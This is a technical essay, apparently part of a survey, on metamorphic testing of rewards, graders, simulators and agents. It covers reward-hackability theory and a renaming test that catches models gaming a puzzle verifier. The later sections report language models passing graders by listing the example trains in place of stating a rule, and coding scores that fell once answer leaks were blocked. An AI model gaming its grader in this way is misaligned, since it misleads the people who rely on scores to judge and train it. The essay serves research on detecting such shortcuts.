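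Duque-Torres and colleagues look for patterns in the inputs that cause violations, which could show, for example, that a relation fails when both numbers are 0. They assume that a relation doesn't apply if it is violated every time and the tester has ruled out an obvious fault. That assumption is risky for rewards. The flipped sign in OpenAI's text-continuation experiment would have made nearly every degradation test fail, so someone should read a relation that always fails before discarding it.

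False alarms can be common. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports a study that ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found only about 62 percent genuine. One cause of the false alarms was the difficulty of judging whether two differently worded answers meant the same thing. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), the study's full account, attributes 31 percent of the false alarms in question answering to an unreliable similarity measure. Tests of a grader avoid this problem because they compare scores, but the tester still has to be sure that the altered answer means what it should.

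Vague relations have the opposite fault, because no reward can violate them. For example, every reward satisfies "the score may fall after a collision". *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025), which evaluates relations written by ChatGPT, gives lower scores to relations whose expected result includes words like "may" or "could".

### Small differences and tolerances

A relation can also be right in substance but too strict about numbers. *DeepTest* (2017) tested neural networks that steer cars by showing them the same scene in different weather. Requiring identical steering angles would have produced many false alarms, while a very loose requirement would have missed real errors. *DeepTest* therefore allowed a deviation based on the network's error on the original images, with an adjustable factor that set how strict the test was.

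Physics simulators have a similar problem. Because they advance in small time steps, even a correct simulator may, for example, conserve energy only approximately. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) counts a violation as evidence of a fault only if it exceeds a tolerance that the correct program stays within. When no correct program is available, the tester can halve the time step. If the discrepancy shrinks accordingly, the step size is the likely cause.

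A test misses any flaw whose effect is smaller than its tolerance, and repetition can make that effect large. If the tolerance is 0.01 points and a detour gains 0.004, a test with one detour passes, but an agent that makes the detour 1,000 times gains 4 points. Testers should repeat the detour many times in the follow-up case, so that the total gain exceeds the tolerance.

### Graders that disagree with themselves

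A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same answer in different runs. If it passes a particular answer 90 percent of the time, two independent runs on that answer will disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. In 1,000 pairs of such answers, about 180 would therefore appear to violate an invariance relation even if the change between the paired answers had no effect.

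Real judges are much less consistent on some questions than on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small, older OpenAI models chose between two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions, with the order of the answers shuffled. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts went against the majority for that question. The rate for the median question was only 4 to 6 percent, depending on the model, but about a quarter of the questions had rates above 20 percent. The answers were deliberately close in quality, so this was a hard test.

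Newer models still grade difficult material inconsistently. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, had two judges grade 52 research submissions four times each. GPT-6-Astra gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5 percent of the submissions, compared with 57.7 percent for Claude-Opus-5.5. Claude was more consistent on individual items in the grading scheme, but a submission had to pass every item at a given stage, so one changed verdict could change the grade. GPT-6-Astra was perfectly consistent on one of the pass decisions, partly because it failed every submission.

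The simplest remedy is to run each case several times and take the majority verdict. If the judge passes an answer 90 percent of the time, the majority of five independent runs fails it only about 0.9 percent of the time. Two such majorities disagree 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for two single runs. Yagubyan found that it took an average of 11 runs for the majority to match the 50-run verdict with 95 percent probability.

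However, a majority vote can hide a flaw that matters in training. If the environment calls the judge once per answer, a bad answer that passes one time in ten earns a reward that often, though it would almost never win a majority vote. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* recommends comparing whole distributions of results, which for a pass/fail grader means comparing pass rates. Comparing pass rates takes more runs, and a tester needs 29 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing that bad answer pass even once.

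Statistical tests also produce false alarms when a tester checks many pairs. If each pair has a 1 percent chance of failing by luck, about 10 of 1,000 pairs with no real flaw will fail. The tester can rerun those 10 with fresh samples and the same threshold. On average, only about 0.1 of them would fail again by luck, while a pair with a large, real difference usually would fail again.

Weaker effects may show up only across the whole set. Suppose a tester makes a harmless change to 1,000 answers, and 190 verdicts change. If the change has no effect, about 95 verdicts should go from pass to fail and about 95 from fail to pass, with a standard deviation of about 7. A split of 130 to 60 would be about five standard deviations from even, too far to be plausibly due to chance. This paired test compares each answer with its own altered copy, so it doesn't matter that some answers are much easier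 to grade than others.

The same idea can detect changes in the grader itself. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that mark essays, upgrading a model shifted its scores by up to 13 percent of the scale. Scoring the same 20 essays before and after caught four of the five shifts in the study. A team that scores its source cases with one version and its follow-up cases with another could mistake such a shift for a flaw in the reward.

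More runs reduce random error but don't correct a false relation. The large-language-model study reran 99,099 failing pairs until each had ten results. All ten runs failed for 21 percent of genuine violations and 23 percent of false alarms, so trusting only the most repeatable failures would not have improved accuracy.

### When a reward cannot be hacked

Even with perfect relations and no noise, a tester may want to know whether optimising R could ever make behaviour worse by the standard of R*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when it could not. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total rewards that policy π earns under two reward functions, R₁ and R₂. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

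J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. A tie under one reward doesn't count as a reversal.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. If the written reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher under the written reward than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower under the true reward. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as cleaning each room is all-or-nothing. The robot can then raise its written score only by cleaning more of those two rooms, which adds at least 1 point to its true score. It can lose at most 1 point by leaving the kitchen dirty, so its true score never falls.

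That protection disappears once the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean the attic with probability 0.6 and do nothing else, while another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy has the higher expected written reward (0.6 versus 0.5), but the second has the higher expected true reward (1.5 versus 0.6).

Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens very generally. They assume an environment with finitely many states, all reachable, and finitely many actions, at least two. The reward depends only on the current step, and a policy's action probabilities depend only on the current state. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two rewards that are unhackable on the whole set rank all its policies identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy in the set the same value. Roughly, a set contains an open set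 if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all policies contains an open set, and so does the set of policies that score within a fixed margin of the best, however narrow the margin, so the result still applies when bad policies are ignored.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves a more general version. In its argument, each policy is like a point on a map, and each reward is like a landscape over that map. Wherever two landscapes don't slope in exactly the same direction, some small step goes uphill on one and downhill on the other, and the policies at either end of that step form a reversed pair. An open set of policies always has room for such a step.

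Skalse and colleagues showed that, for any finite set of policies, every reward can be paired with a second reward so that the pair is unhackable, and the second reward ranks the policies differently without giving them all the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that their proof assumed without stating. If each policy is represented as a point by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted, the points must not all lie on one line. The policies that always choose the same action in a given state form a finite set, but neural networks trained by reinforcement learning usually assign probabilities to actions and can adjust them continuously.

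The condition is therefore extremely hard to meet. A rescaled copy of R* meets it, and so does R* with a correct potential-based bonus, but a reward that merely resembles R* almost never will. Failing the condition doesn't mean training will go wrong. In the paper's words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition also counts a reward as hackable for undervaluing excellent behaviour, even if the agent is unlikely to find that behaviour, as when an agent learning to wash dishes would have to solve climate change. A less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes from Laidlaw and colleagues, considers only written rewards that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a reward is hackable if fully optimising it gives a policy that is worse than the reference policy under the true reward.

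The theorem means that passing any finite number of degradation tests can't establish that a reward is unhackable, except in trivially small environments. Suppose the written reward gives the robot 1 point for cleaning the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.9 for the kitchen. The robot can clean eight different combinations of rooms, and whenever the true reward ranks one combination strictly above another, the written reward does too, so every degradation test passes. But suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic 5 percent of the time. The written reward gives the first policy 1 point and the second 0.95 on average, so it ranks the first higher, while the true values are 1 and 1.05. An invariance test that swaps the kitchen for the attic would expose this error, but most tasks have no symmetry that determines every weight.

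The reversal in this example is small, and no reversal under that reward can lose more than a tenth of a room. Skalse and colleagues suggest ignoring reversals below some chosen size, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* derives such a limit for faulty simulators. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.001 in total variation, a standard measure of the gap between two distributions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the maximum score is 10, and one policy can't beat another by more than 0.1 points in the simulator while losing to it by more than 0.1 points in reality. With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum score is 100 and the guaranteed limit rises to 10 points. An error that is harmless in a short task may therefore matter in a long one, so the tester should tighten the tolerance for longer tasks.

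## What has metamorphic testing found in agents and simulators?

Studies have found many faults by running metamorphic tests on trained policies. A few recent studies have also found many by using closely related methods to check simulators, or the connection between a simulator and the training program. But none of these studies planted a fault in the code that computes the reward, so their evidence about reward flaws is indirect.

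### Failing the easier case

Other cars can make a crash unavoidable, so a crash alone doesn't prove that a driving policy is bad. Confirming that a better policy would have avoided it normally requires working out the best possible policy, which is impractical for most tasks. In *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022), Eniser, Gros and colleagues instead compare how the same policy performs in a situation and in an easier version of it. If the policy gets through heavy traffic but crashes after the tester removes one of the cars, the crash was avoidable, because the same driving decisions would have worked on the emptier road.

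When the traffic is random, the argument needs probabilities. Let p(s) be the probability that the policy crashes from situation s, and let p*(s) be the lowest crash probability that any policy could achieve from there. If t is an easier version of s, then p*(t) ≤ p*(s). Now suppose the policy crashes more often on the easier version. Then

p(t) > p(s) ≥ p*(s) ≥ p*(t),

so some other policy would do better on t. For example, if the policy crashes on 10 percent of runs in the original traffic and on 30 percent with one car fewer, a better policy could avoid at least two thirds of the crashes on the emptier road.

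Eniser and colleagues tried this on three games. In Highway, a car has to reach the end of a two-lane road, and removing a car ahead makes the case easier. They lowered the ground in Lunar Lander to give the ship more time, and smoothed the rough terrain that a two-legged robot crosses in Bipedal Walker. All three policies were well trained. A program generated varied situations through random moves, then compared the policy's result in each with its results in up to 500 slightly harder versions.

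Highway was small enough for the researchers to check exactly which crashes were avoidable, so they could count what their method missed. In an average 24-hour run, it found 553 of the 589 situations where the policy crashed more often than it had to, or about 94 percent. A quicker variant, which fixed the random events and ran each case once, found 71 of 80. For comparison, they tried a rule that the policy should make the same first decision in the harder and easier versions, which found only 40 of the 80.

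The method is most useful where many failures are unavoidable. In Lunar Lander, at least half of the crashes were unavoidable, so reporting every crash as a bug would have been wrong at least half the time. The quick version found an average of 59 bugs in Lunar Lander and 13 in Bipedal Walker. These totals depend heavily on how the tester chooses the situations. When the researchers stopped requiring the situations to differ, the Lunar Lander count rose to 336, but the bugs were more alike.

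Gross and colleagues repeated the method with their tool *Gimitest* on Cart Pole, where a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. They treated starts with the pole closer to vertical as easier, and found more than 100 cases where the policy balanced the pole from a larger lean but dropped it from a smaller one. This relation is better tested with the pole starting at rest, because a smaller lean isn't always easier when the pole is moving. A pole that is already swinging back up may stop near vertical from a large lean but swing past vertical and fall the other way from a small one.

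### Nine relations for any agent

The easier-case relation requires knowing what makes a task easier. *MDPMORPH*, by Li and colleagues, uses nine relations that need almost no knowledge of the task. They fall into five groups, and the table gives the average share of faulty agents that the relations in each group detected.

| Change to the run | What must hold | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker |
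|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different start (3 relations) | First action stays the same or close | 74–77% | 84–88% | 79–94% |
| Same start, more steps (1) | Total reward is higher by a set amount | 68% | 96% | 70% |
| Slightly different start (3) | Final states stay close | 54–63% | 100% | 90–91% |
| Same start, second run (1) | All states stay close | 87% | 83% | 80% |
| Same start, second run (1) | All rewards stay close | 96% | 97% | 96% |

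Li and colleagues made the faulty agents by adding random noise to a trained network's weights, blocking or swapping its neurons, or adding and removing layers. They tested 80 of these mutants for each task. A single relation detected 84 percent of them on average, and every mutant violated at least one relation.

Li, Zheng and colleagues describe one of these violations in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH*. A Cart Pole mutant balanced the pole on its first run. On a second run from the same start, it kept pushing the cart the wrong way and the pole soon fell. The runs could differ because the researchers had added a little random noise to the cart's movement, which a sound policy would have corrected for.

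Most of the mutants were easy to detect, however. The median mutant in Cart Pole and Bipedal Walker never completed the task, while the original agents completed at least 90 percent of their attempts. Only nine of the 240 mutants completed as many attempts as the original, so a tester who counted successes would have seen a drop in the other 231. Running all nine relations on a suite of 100 cases also took about seven hours in Lunar Lander and nine hours in Bipedal Walker.

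The relations need thresholds for what counts as close, and *MDPMORPH* can set these automatically. It runs the current agent on thousands of cases and loosens the threshold for a relation whenever the agent violates that relation. In the experiment, the original agents caused no false alarms with these thresholds, but the procedure treats any fault they already had as correct. Li and colleagues point out that thresholds set this way can only test later versions of the same agent. A team training its first agent would have to choose the thresholds by hand.

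The most sensitive relation compares rewards, but it would miss many reward bugs. If the code flipped the sign of every reward, for example, the rewards from two runs would differ by as much as before. In Cart Pole, every step earns 1 point, so two reward sequences can differ only in length. The relation on longer runs could catch a flipped sign, because the total would fall as the run went on, but only in tasks where the correct total keeps rising.

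### Rules that should carry over

Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, summarise a trained policy's decisions as simple rules, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north" in a Pac-Man game. They then use the game's symmetry to rewrite each rule for the other three directions and force the policy to follow the new rules. If its average reward rises significantly, the policy probably had not learned that the same rule applies in every direction.

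The tests covered policies in six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks. Depending on the task, between 5 and 16 percent of the rule sets exposed a weakness. The lower figure is weak evidence, since a test with a 5 percent significance threshold could produce nearly that many positives by chance. Randomly generated rules did better than the rewritten ones in three of the driving tasks, but worse in the other two and in all six Pac-Man levels.

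Combining the useful rules improved the policies more than extra training did. In the largest Pac-Man level with power-up capsules, the average reward rose from about 1,590 to 2,014, while training for twice as long gave an average of 1,552. In one driving task, combining the rules raised the average reward from 48 to 194, while longer training raised it to 74.

This method measures improvement by the reward, so it can't expose a flawed reward. In CoastRunners, a rule that sent the boat back to the three reappearing targets would have raised its score, so the tester would have counted not circling them as a weakness.

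Testers can use similar relations for language-model agents. For example, an agent asked to book the cheapest morning flight to Rome should choose the same flight when the user rewords the request. This property is called semantic invariance. The tester should compare the bookings rather than the wording of the agent's replies. A violation shows that the agent is unreliable, but not whether its training reward encouraged the wrong booking.

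### Changing the reward on purpose

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*, test the program that trains the agent, on the premise that if a tester changes the reward, the agent's behaviour should change to match. They create a random policy by picking some states and assigning an action to each. They then write a reward for choosing those actions in or near those states, train an agent on it and check whether the agent's behaviour moves towards that policy.

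Exact matches are rare in tasks with continuous states, so the test measures agreement using fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1. For example, if the agent's state matches a listed state to a degree of 0.8 and its action matches the listed action to a degree of 0.5, that step scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The average score should rise during training and not collapse after it levels off. The test is repeated with ten invented policies, and the program is considered buggy if it passes for fewer than seven.

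To test the method, they made 56 faulty versions of Stable-Baselines3, a popular training library, with mistakes in places such as the loss calculation and the network updates. The method found 19 of the faults. A team of five people, ranging from undergraduates to a PhD holder, found 31 by watching the agents before and after training and studying the training curves. The people did much better on Frozen Lake, a simple grid game, where they found 23 of 36 faults and the method found 9. On Mountain Car, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the method found 10 of 20 and the people found 8, too small a difference to show that either was better. The people also mistook one of the five correct programs for a faulty one, while the method mistook none.

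The pass mark is probably too low. An agent that learns nothing would show a rising trend about half the time by luck, so on the trend check alone it would get at least seven passes out of ten about 17 percent of the time. A fault that only slows learning is even more likely to go undetected.

The test treats each invented reward as correct by definition, so a program that learns correctly from a bad reward should pass. The test can still help find reward flaws, because ruling out the training code leaves fewer explanations for bad behaviour. But it requires ten training runs.

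### Is the reward to blame?

A policy may fail an easier case because training stopped too early, the network generalised badly, the simulator behaves oddly in that situation, or the reward favours the failure.

The Highway task can be used to show how that might happen. Eniser and colleagues gave the car 100 points for reaching the end of the road and −100 for a crash, with a discount factor of 0.95 to encourage speed. The best possible return was about 30, which implies that the fastest drive takes about 24 steps, because 100 × 0.95²⁴ ≈ 29.2. A cautious drive that takes ten steps longer earns 100 × 0.95³⁴ ≈ 17.5. But a fast drive that crashes just before the end on one trip in six averages

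(5/6) × 29.2 − (1/6) × 29.2 ≈ 19.5,

which is more than the cautious drive earns.

Suppose heavy traffic forces every driver to go slowly, and removing one car opens up this fast but risky route. A policy that had learned perfectly from the reward would then crash more often on the emptier road. It would violate the easier-case relation, and more training wouldn't help. The tester would see the same violation if the network had learned badly.

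The tester can often tell these two causes apart by comparing average returns. The decisions that worked in heavy traffic would also be safe on the emptier road, so the tester can run both ways of driving there many times. If the driving that crashes more often has the higher average return, as in this example, the reward is at fault. If it has the lower one, the reward already favoured the safer driving and the policy failed to learn it. Comparing one crash with one safe arrival would again miss the flaw, because the crash would score −29.2 and the safe arrival 17.5.

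A fault in the simulator can also distort this comparison, since both drives run inside it. The comparison also needs a trained policy, so a team can't use it to check the reward before the first training run. The team could use a policy from an earlier version of the task or train a small one with little compute, but a weak policy may never reach the situations where the reward is wrong.

### Checking the physics

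To check simulators, Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael look for invariants, which are equations that a correct simulator should always satisfy. Some must hold at every moment. For instance, a robot arm's joint angles and link lengths determine its fingertip's position. Others require a quantity to stay constant during a run, such as the total energy of a frictionless arm with its motors off.

An invariant can be checked within a single run, so it isn't quite a metamorphic relation. The method comes closer to metamorphic testing when it compares how well a suspect simulator and a trusted one satisfy the same equations.

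Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael planted 15 faults in their own versions of two standard tasks: Acrobot, where a two-link arm has to swing itself up, and Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target. Seven of the faults were wrong constants, such as a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0. The others included a missing term in the equations of motion and sensor readings in the wrong order. Without measurement noise, the method detected all 15 faults and identified which equations each one broke. For all seven wrong constants, it also identified which constant was wrong and recovered its value almost exactly. It raised no false alarms on two correct simulators.

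A much simpler test, which starts the suspect and trusted simulators from the same state and compares their readings, also detected all 15 faults. When the researchers added a little noise, it still detected every fault, while the equations detected 12. The equations helped mainly with finding the cause, because a wrong mass changes every reading at once and the differences alone don't identify it. Even for finding the cause, the choice of statistical method mattered little. An ordinary statistical test located 14 of the 15 faults when given the errors in the same equations.

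Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael also audited past releases of Gym and Gymnasium, two widely used libraries of training environments, and of the software that connects them to the MuJoCo physics engine. They compared 350 pairs of releases across 11 environments, using the same starting states and sequences of actions. If the physics code hasn't changed, the results should match almost to the last digit. They found no changes in the physics. In 275 pairs the results were identical, and nearly all the others differed only by tiny rounding errors.

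The exceptions came from a double pendulum, which is chaotic, so small rounding errors grow quickly. In thirteen pairs of releases, the readings differed by at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after one step, but eventually by 0.045 to about 10, which looked like a major change in the physics. The gap grew about tenfold every 32 steps, so it would take roughly 470 steps to reach 0.1. A tester who replays actions in a chaotic simulator should compare the first few steps, before rounding errors grow.

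The audit did find a real inconsistency in Reacher. The simulator reports the joint angles from the end of each time step but the fingertip's position from partway through it, so the equation linking them was off by about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Adding one function call to update the position reduced the error to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. The original error was far too small to affect training, but with a reward based on the fingertip's distance from the target, a much longer lag of the same kind would reward the agent for an earlier fingertip position.

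A simulator's own inaccuracy can hide faults, as it did in Acrobot. At the default time step of 0.2 seconds, Acrobot's energy drifts by about 0.36 percent even when the code is correct. This drift kept the energy equation from locating even a 30 percent error in a mass or a length. With a time step of 0.05 seconds, the method could locate errors of 0.1 percent. The drift did not stop the direct comparison from immediately detecting a 1 percent error in a length.

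### Faults between the environment and the trainer

A correct simulator and a correct reward function can still produce bad training data if the connection between them and the training program is faulty. Gou and Lu built a system called PlugRL to study this connection. In their experiments, the learning curves did not reveal most of the faults they introduced. Even when they corrupted every value of a given kind, such as every reward or every action, a threshold on the learning curve detected only 33 to 48 percent of the faulty runs, depending on the task.

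Ordinary randomness explains much of this. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal learns to run, corrupting a single value changed the final return by a median of 85 points, while the returns of correct runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 146. Gou and Lu also checked whether each final return was an outlier compared with ten correct runs, but this caught at most 21 percent of the runs in which only some values were wrong.

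Keeping two records of each run worked much better. One record, kept at the environment, lists every observation the environment sends, every action it receives and every reward it returns. The other lists what the trainer sends and receives. Gou and Lu compared the two step by step in three tasks. The comparison caught all 585 runs with a fault in transit and identified the first wrong value in each, with no false alarms in 81 other runs. It added a median of 3 percent to the training time on Pendulum.

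The detection rate is perfect because Gou and Lu define these faults as differences between the data on the two sides. The useful results are that the method has low overhead and locates each fault exactly. The records also worked when the environment and the trainer ran on different machines, where rounding differences prevent an exact comparison of the final networks.

Another of their checks is a true metamorphic relation. It makes a change that shouldn't matter, such as delaying every message by a millisecond, then trains again with the same random seed and requires the final network to be identical byte for byte. On Pendulum and HalfCheetah, the network stayed identical in all 48 runs with harmless changes or mistakes only in the log, and changed in all 504 runs with a fault in transit. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping task, the relation missed 12 faults because the trainer never used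 the corrupted value. The check needs two complete training runs, so it suits small test tasks better than large models.

Faults like these occur in real software. From an environment's second episode onward, one mode of Gymnasium 1.3 left the first reward out of each episode's statistics and counted one step too few. A 200-step Cart Pole episode would have appeared in the log as 199 steps and 199 points. The agent still received the missing reward, but a researcher comparing two methods could have reported the wrong scores. Version 1.22 of PettingZoo, a library for tasks with several agents, turned some continuous actions into whole numbers, so a command to turn a wheel by 0.7 could have reached the simulator as 0.

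When the records match, a team still has to test the reward function itself. If the function rewards a robot for walking away from its goal, both records will contain the same wrong reward.

### Scripted policies

A tester can check the reward and the simulator together before training by running a scripted policy, which is a fixed list of actions or a simple hand-written rule. For example, a script might fire the main engine whenever the ship falls too fast. The release audit by Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael replayed fixed actions to compare the physics, and a tester could record the rewards during the same replay with almost no extra work.

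Lunar Lander shows how this could expose a reward bug. Apart from one-off bonuses and penalties, Li and colleagues give its reward for each step as

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) − 0.3(m + k),

where m and k are the power of the main and side engines. The potential Φ(s) is −100 times the sum of the ship's distance from the pad, its speed and its tilt. The first two terms telescope, so the total for a run depends only on its first state, its last state and the fuel it used.

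Suppose a ship starts upright at a distance of 1.4 with a speed of 0.5, so its potential is −190. One script leaves the engines off. The ship ends at a distance of 1.0 with a speed of 0.9, so its potential is still −190 and it earns 0. Another script runs the main engine at half power for 20 steps. The ship ends at a distance of 1.2 with a speed of 0.3, for a potential of −150. It gains 40 points and loses 0.3 × 0.5 × 20 = 3 for fuel, so it earns 37. The two scripts' rewards must therefore differ by 37 points. If the code adds the fuel penalty instead of subtracting it, they will differ by 43. The tester can spot this error without knowing what a good landing should score. A learning curve would be unlikely to reveal such a small error.

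A tester can also use scripts to check that one episode doesn't affect the next. They run a script on its own, then run it again from the same start after a different episode. The rewards should be the same in both runs. Suppose the code stores the last potential but doesn't reset it between episodes. If the previous episode ended with a perfect landing, where the potential is 0, the next episode's first reward will be 190 points too low. This test uses the same-start relation from *MDPMORPH*, with a script in place of the trained network.

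To find reward bugs with these checks, the tester needs scripts whose ranking is obvious. For instance, a ship that hovers until its fuel runs out should not outscore one that lands safely.

Good behaviour can be hard to script. Making a two-legged robot walk, for example, is much harder to script than dropping a ship. The tester can instead record an older policy's actions and replay them with the same random seed, as long as the physics hasn't changed, but the recordings contain only behaviour that the older policy had learned.

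## Can renaming the objects in a task expose a shortcut?

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) introduced isomorphic perturbation testing, the closest published link between a metamorphic relation and reward hacking. Unlike the tests on agents and simulators, it checks whether a model has learned to exploit its grader. After a model answers a puzzle, the researchers rename the objects in the puzzle and grade the same answer again. An answer that states a real pattern should still pass, while one that relies on the names should fail.

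### A puzzle about trains

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) presented in *SLR*. Each puzzle describes trains and their cars, labels every train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short rule that explains the labels. A program makes up a hidden rule, generates trains, labels them with the rule and writes out the puzzle, so every puzzle has a reference solution. The 20 difficulty levels range from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five.

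The 2026 paper illustrates the problem with two trains. The first, train0, has a red car called car0 and goes east. The second, train1, has a blue car called car1 and goes west. The intended answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. In Prolog, a programming language for logic, that is

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

where `:-` means "if", and T and C stand for any train and any car. The shortcut is

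`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

which just repeats the labels from the puzzle and predicts nothing about a third train.

A correct answer may differ from the reference solution, because the same rule can be written in many ways and other rules may fit too. With only these two trains, "eastbound if it has no blue car" works equally well. The grader in *SLR* therefore combines the answer with the facts about the trains and checks that together they imply "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for no westbound one. The list satisfies both conditions, so it gets full marks.

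### Renaming the trains

The test has four steps:

1. The model writes one answer to the original puzzle.
2. The grader checks the answer against the original facts and labels.
3. A program gives every train and car a new name. Here train0 and car0 become t1 and c1, and train1 and car1 become t2 and c2. The colours stay the same and each train keeps its direction, so t1 has a red car and goes east.
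4. The grader checks the same answer against the renamed puzzle.

| Answer | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound if it has a red car | Pass | Pass |
| train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound | Pass | Fail |
| Eastbound if it has a blue car | Fail | Fail |

The list fails the second time because the puzzle no longer contains a train0, and nothing in the list implies that t1 goes east.

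To state this formally, let t = (B, E⁺, E⁻) be a task, where B holds the facts about the trains, E⁺ says of each eastbound train that it is eastbound, and E⁻ says the same, falsely, of each westbound train. R(t, H) is 1 if B and the answer H together imply everything in E⁺ and nothing in E⁻, and 0 otherwise. Let ρ be a one-to-one renaming of the trains and cars, and ρ(t) the renamed task. Then H is a reward shortcut for t and ρ if

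R(t, H) = 1 and R(ρ(t), H) = 0.

The metamorphic relation is R(ρ(t), H) = R(t, H), meaning that renaming the objects in task t shouldn't change the reward for rule H. Helff and colleagues use violations to diagnose the model, but a violation is also evidence of a flaw in the grader. The quality of a rule can't depend on what the trains are called, so one of the two scores must be wrong. A rule that only lists trains explains nothing, so the grader was wrong to pass it.

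The new names should not appear anywhere in the original puzzle. If a tester only shuffled the old names, an answer that lists trains by name could still pass by luck. When half the trains go each way, the probability of this is 1/2 for two trains and 1/252 for ten.

A model's answer can look like a rule but only list individual cases. In one puzzle, GPT-5 answered that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or any of several other named cars. Each car belongs to one train, so naming a car identifies its train, and renaming only the trains would not have exposed the shortcut. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal such shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the puzzle asks for a rule, and naming cars is an easy way to make a list look like one. The test uses only final answers, so it can't show which explanation is right.

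Renaming alone can't expose a shortcut that names no objects, such as "a train is eastbound if it is not westbound". This rule appears in the tests for the group's software toolkit, which Helff posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as lukashelff. The original grader accepts the rule because the rule can look up the westbound labels. The toolkit's second check rejects it only because that check also removes those labels. Every train then counts as "not westbound", so the rule classifies them all as eastbound.

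### Which models listed the trains

Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 1,000 puzzles. The models they describe as not trained with RLVR, which include GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini, which they describe as trained with RLVR, produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 on the group's later leaderboard).

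Across all models, 40 shortcuts came from the ten easier levels and 458 from the ten harder ones. This makes sense because the true rule gets much harder to find as the puzzles grow, while a list remains easy to write. GPT-5 Nano produced 368 of the shortcuts, but the pattern is even stronger without it. By the paper's tier-by-tier counts, the other models produced 4 shortcuts on the easier levels and 128 on the harder ones.

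These numbers also show how badly the weaker grader could mislead someone comparing models. The table covers the 250 hardest puzzles. Its last column is the sum of the first two, because the weaker grader accepts both genuine rules and lists.

| Model | Genuine rules | Shortcuts | Score under the weaker grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
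| o3 Mini | 10% | 41% | 51% |
| GPT-5 Nano, medium effort | 3% | 74% | 77% |

GPT-5 would drop from first place to last, and GPT-5 Nano would rise from last to first. Nano had more opportunities to use a shortcut because it solved fewer puzzles, but that explains only part of the difference. Nano used a shortcut on about three quarters of the hardest puzzles it failed to solve, while GPT-5 did so on one in 125.

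The evidence that RLVR causes the shortcuts is weaker. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The OLMo models are openly documented and were all trained with RLVR, but OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1 32B, which was trained with RLVR for longer, produced 13.

The models in the table all date from 2025, and newer ones do much better on this test. In a July 2026 copy of AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, from the same TU Darmstadt group, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2.5 had no shortcuts. OpenAI models released in 2025 accounted for all but 32 of the leaderboard's 1,143 shortcuts, which suggests that something specific to their training mattered more than RLVR in general. The leaderboard also complicates the finding about reasoning effort. At low, medium and high effort, GPT-5 Nano produced 70, 368 and 325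 shortcuts, and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B produced 4, 57 and 11.

A zero on the train puzzles doesn't rule out other kinds of reward hacking. Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, reran two coding benchmarks in a stricter set-up that blocked some ways for answers to leak. On SWE-bench Pro, this lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than 1 point, the newer Opus 4.8's by 14.1 points and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 by 20.7. OpenAI's models generally had smaller drops and no similar increase from older to newer models, so different models stood out here than on the train puzzles.

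### Two training runs

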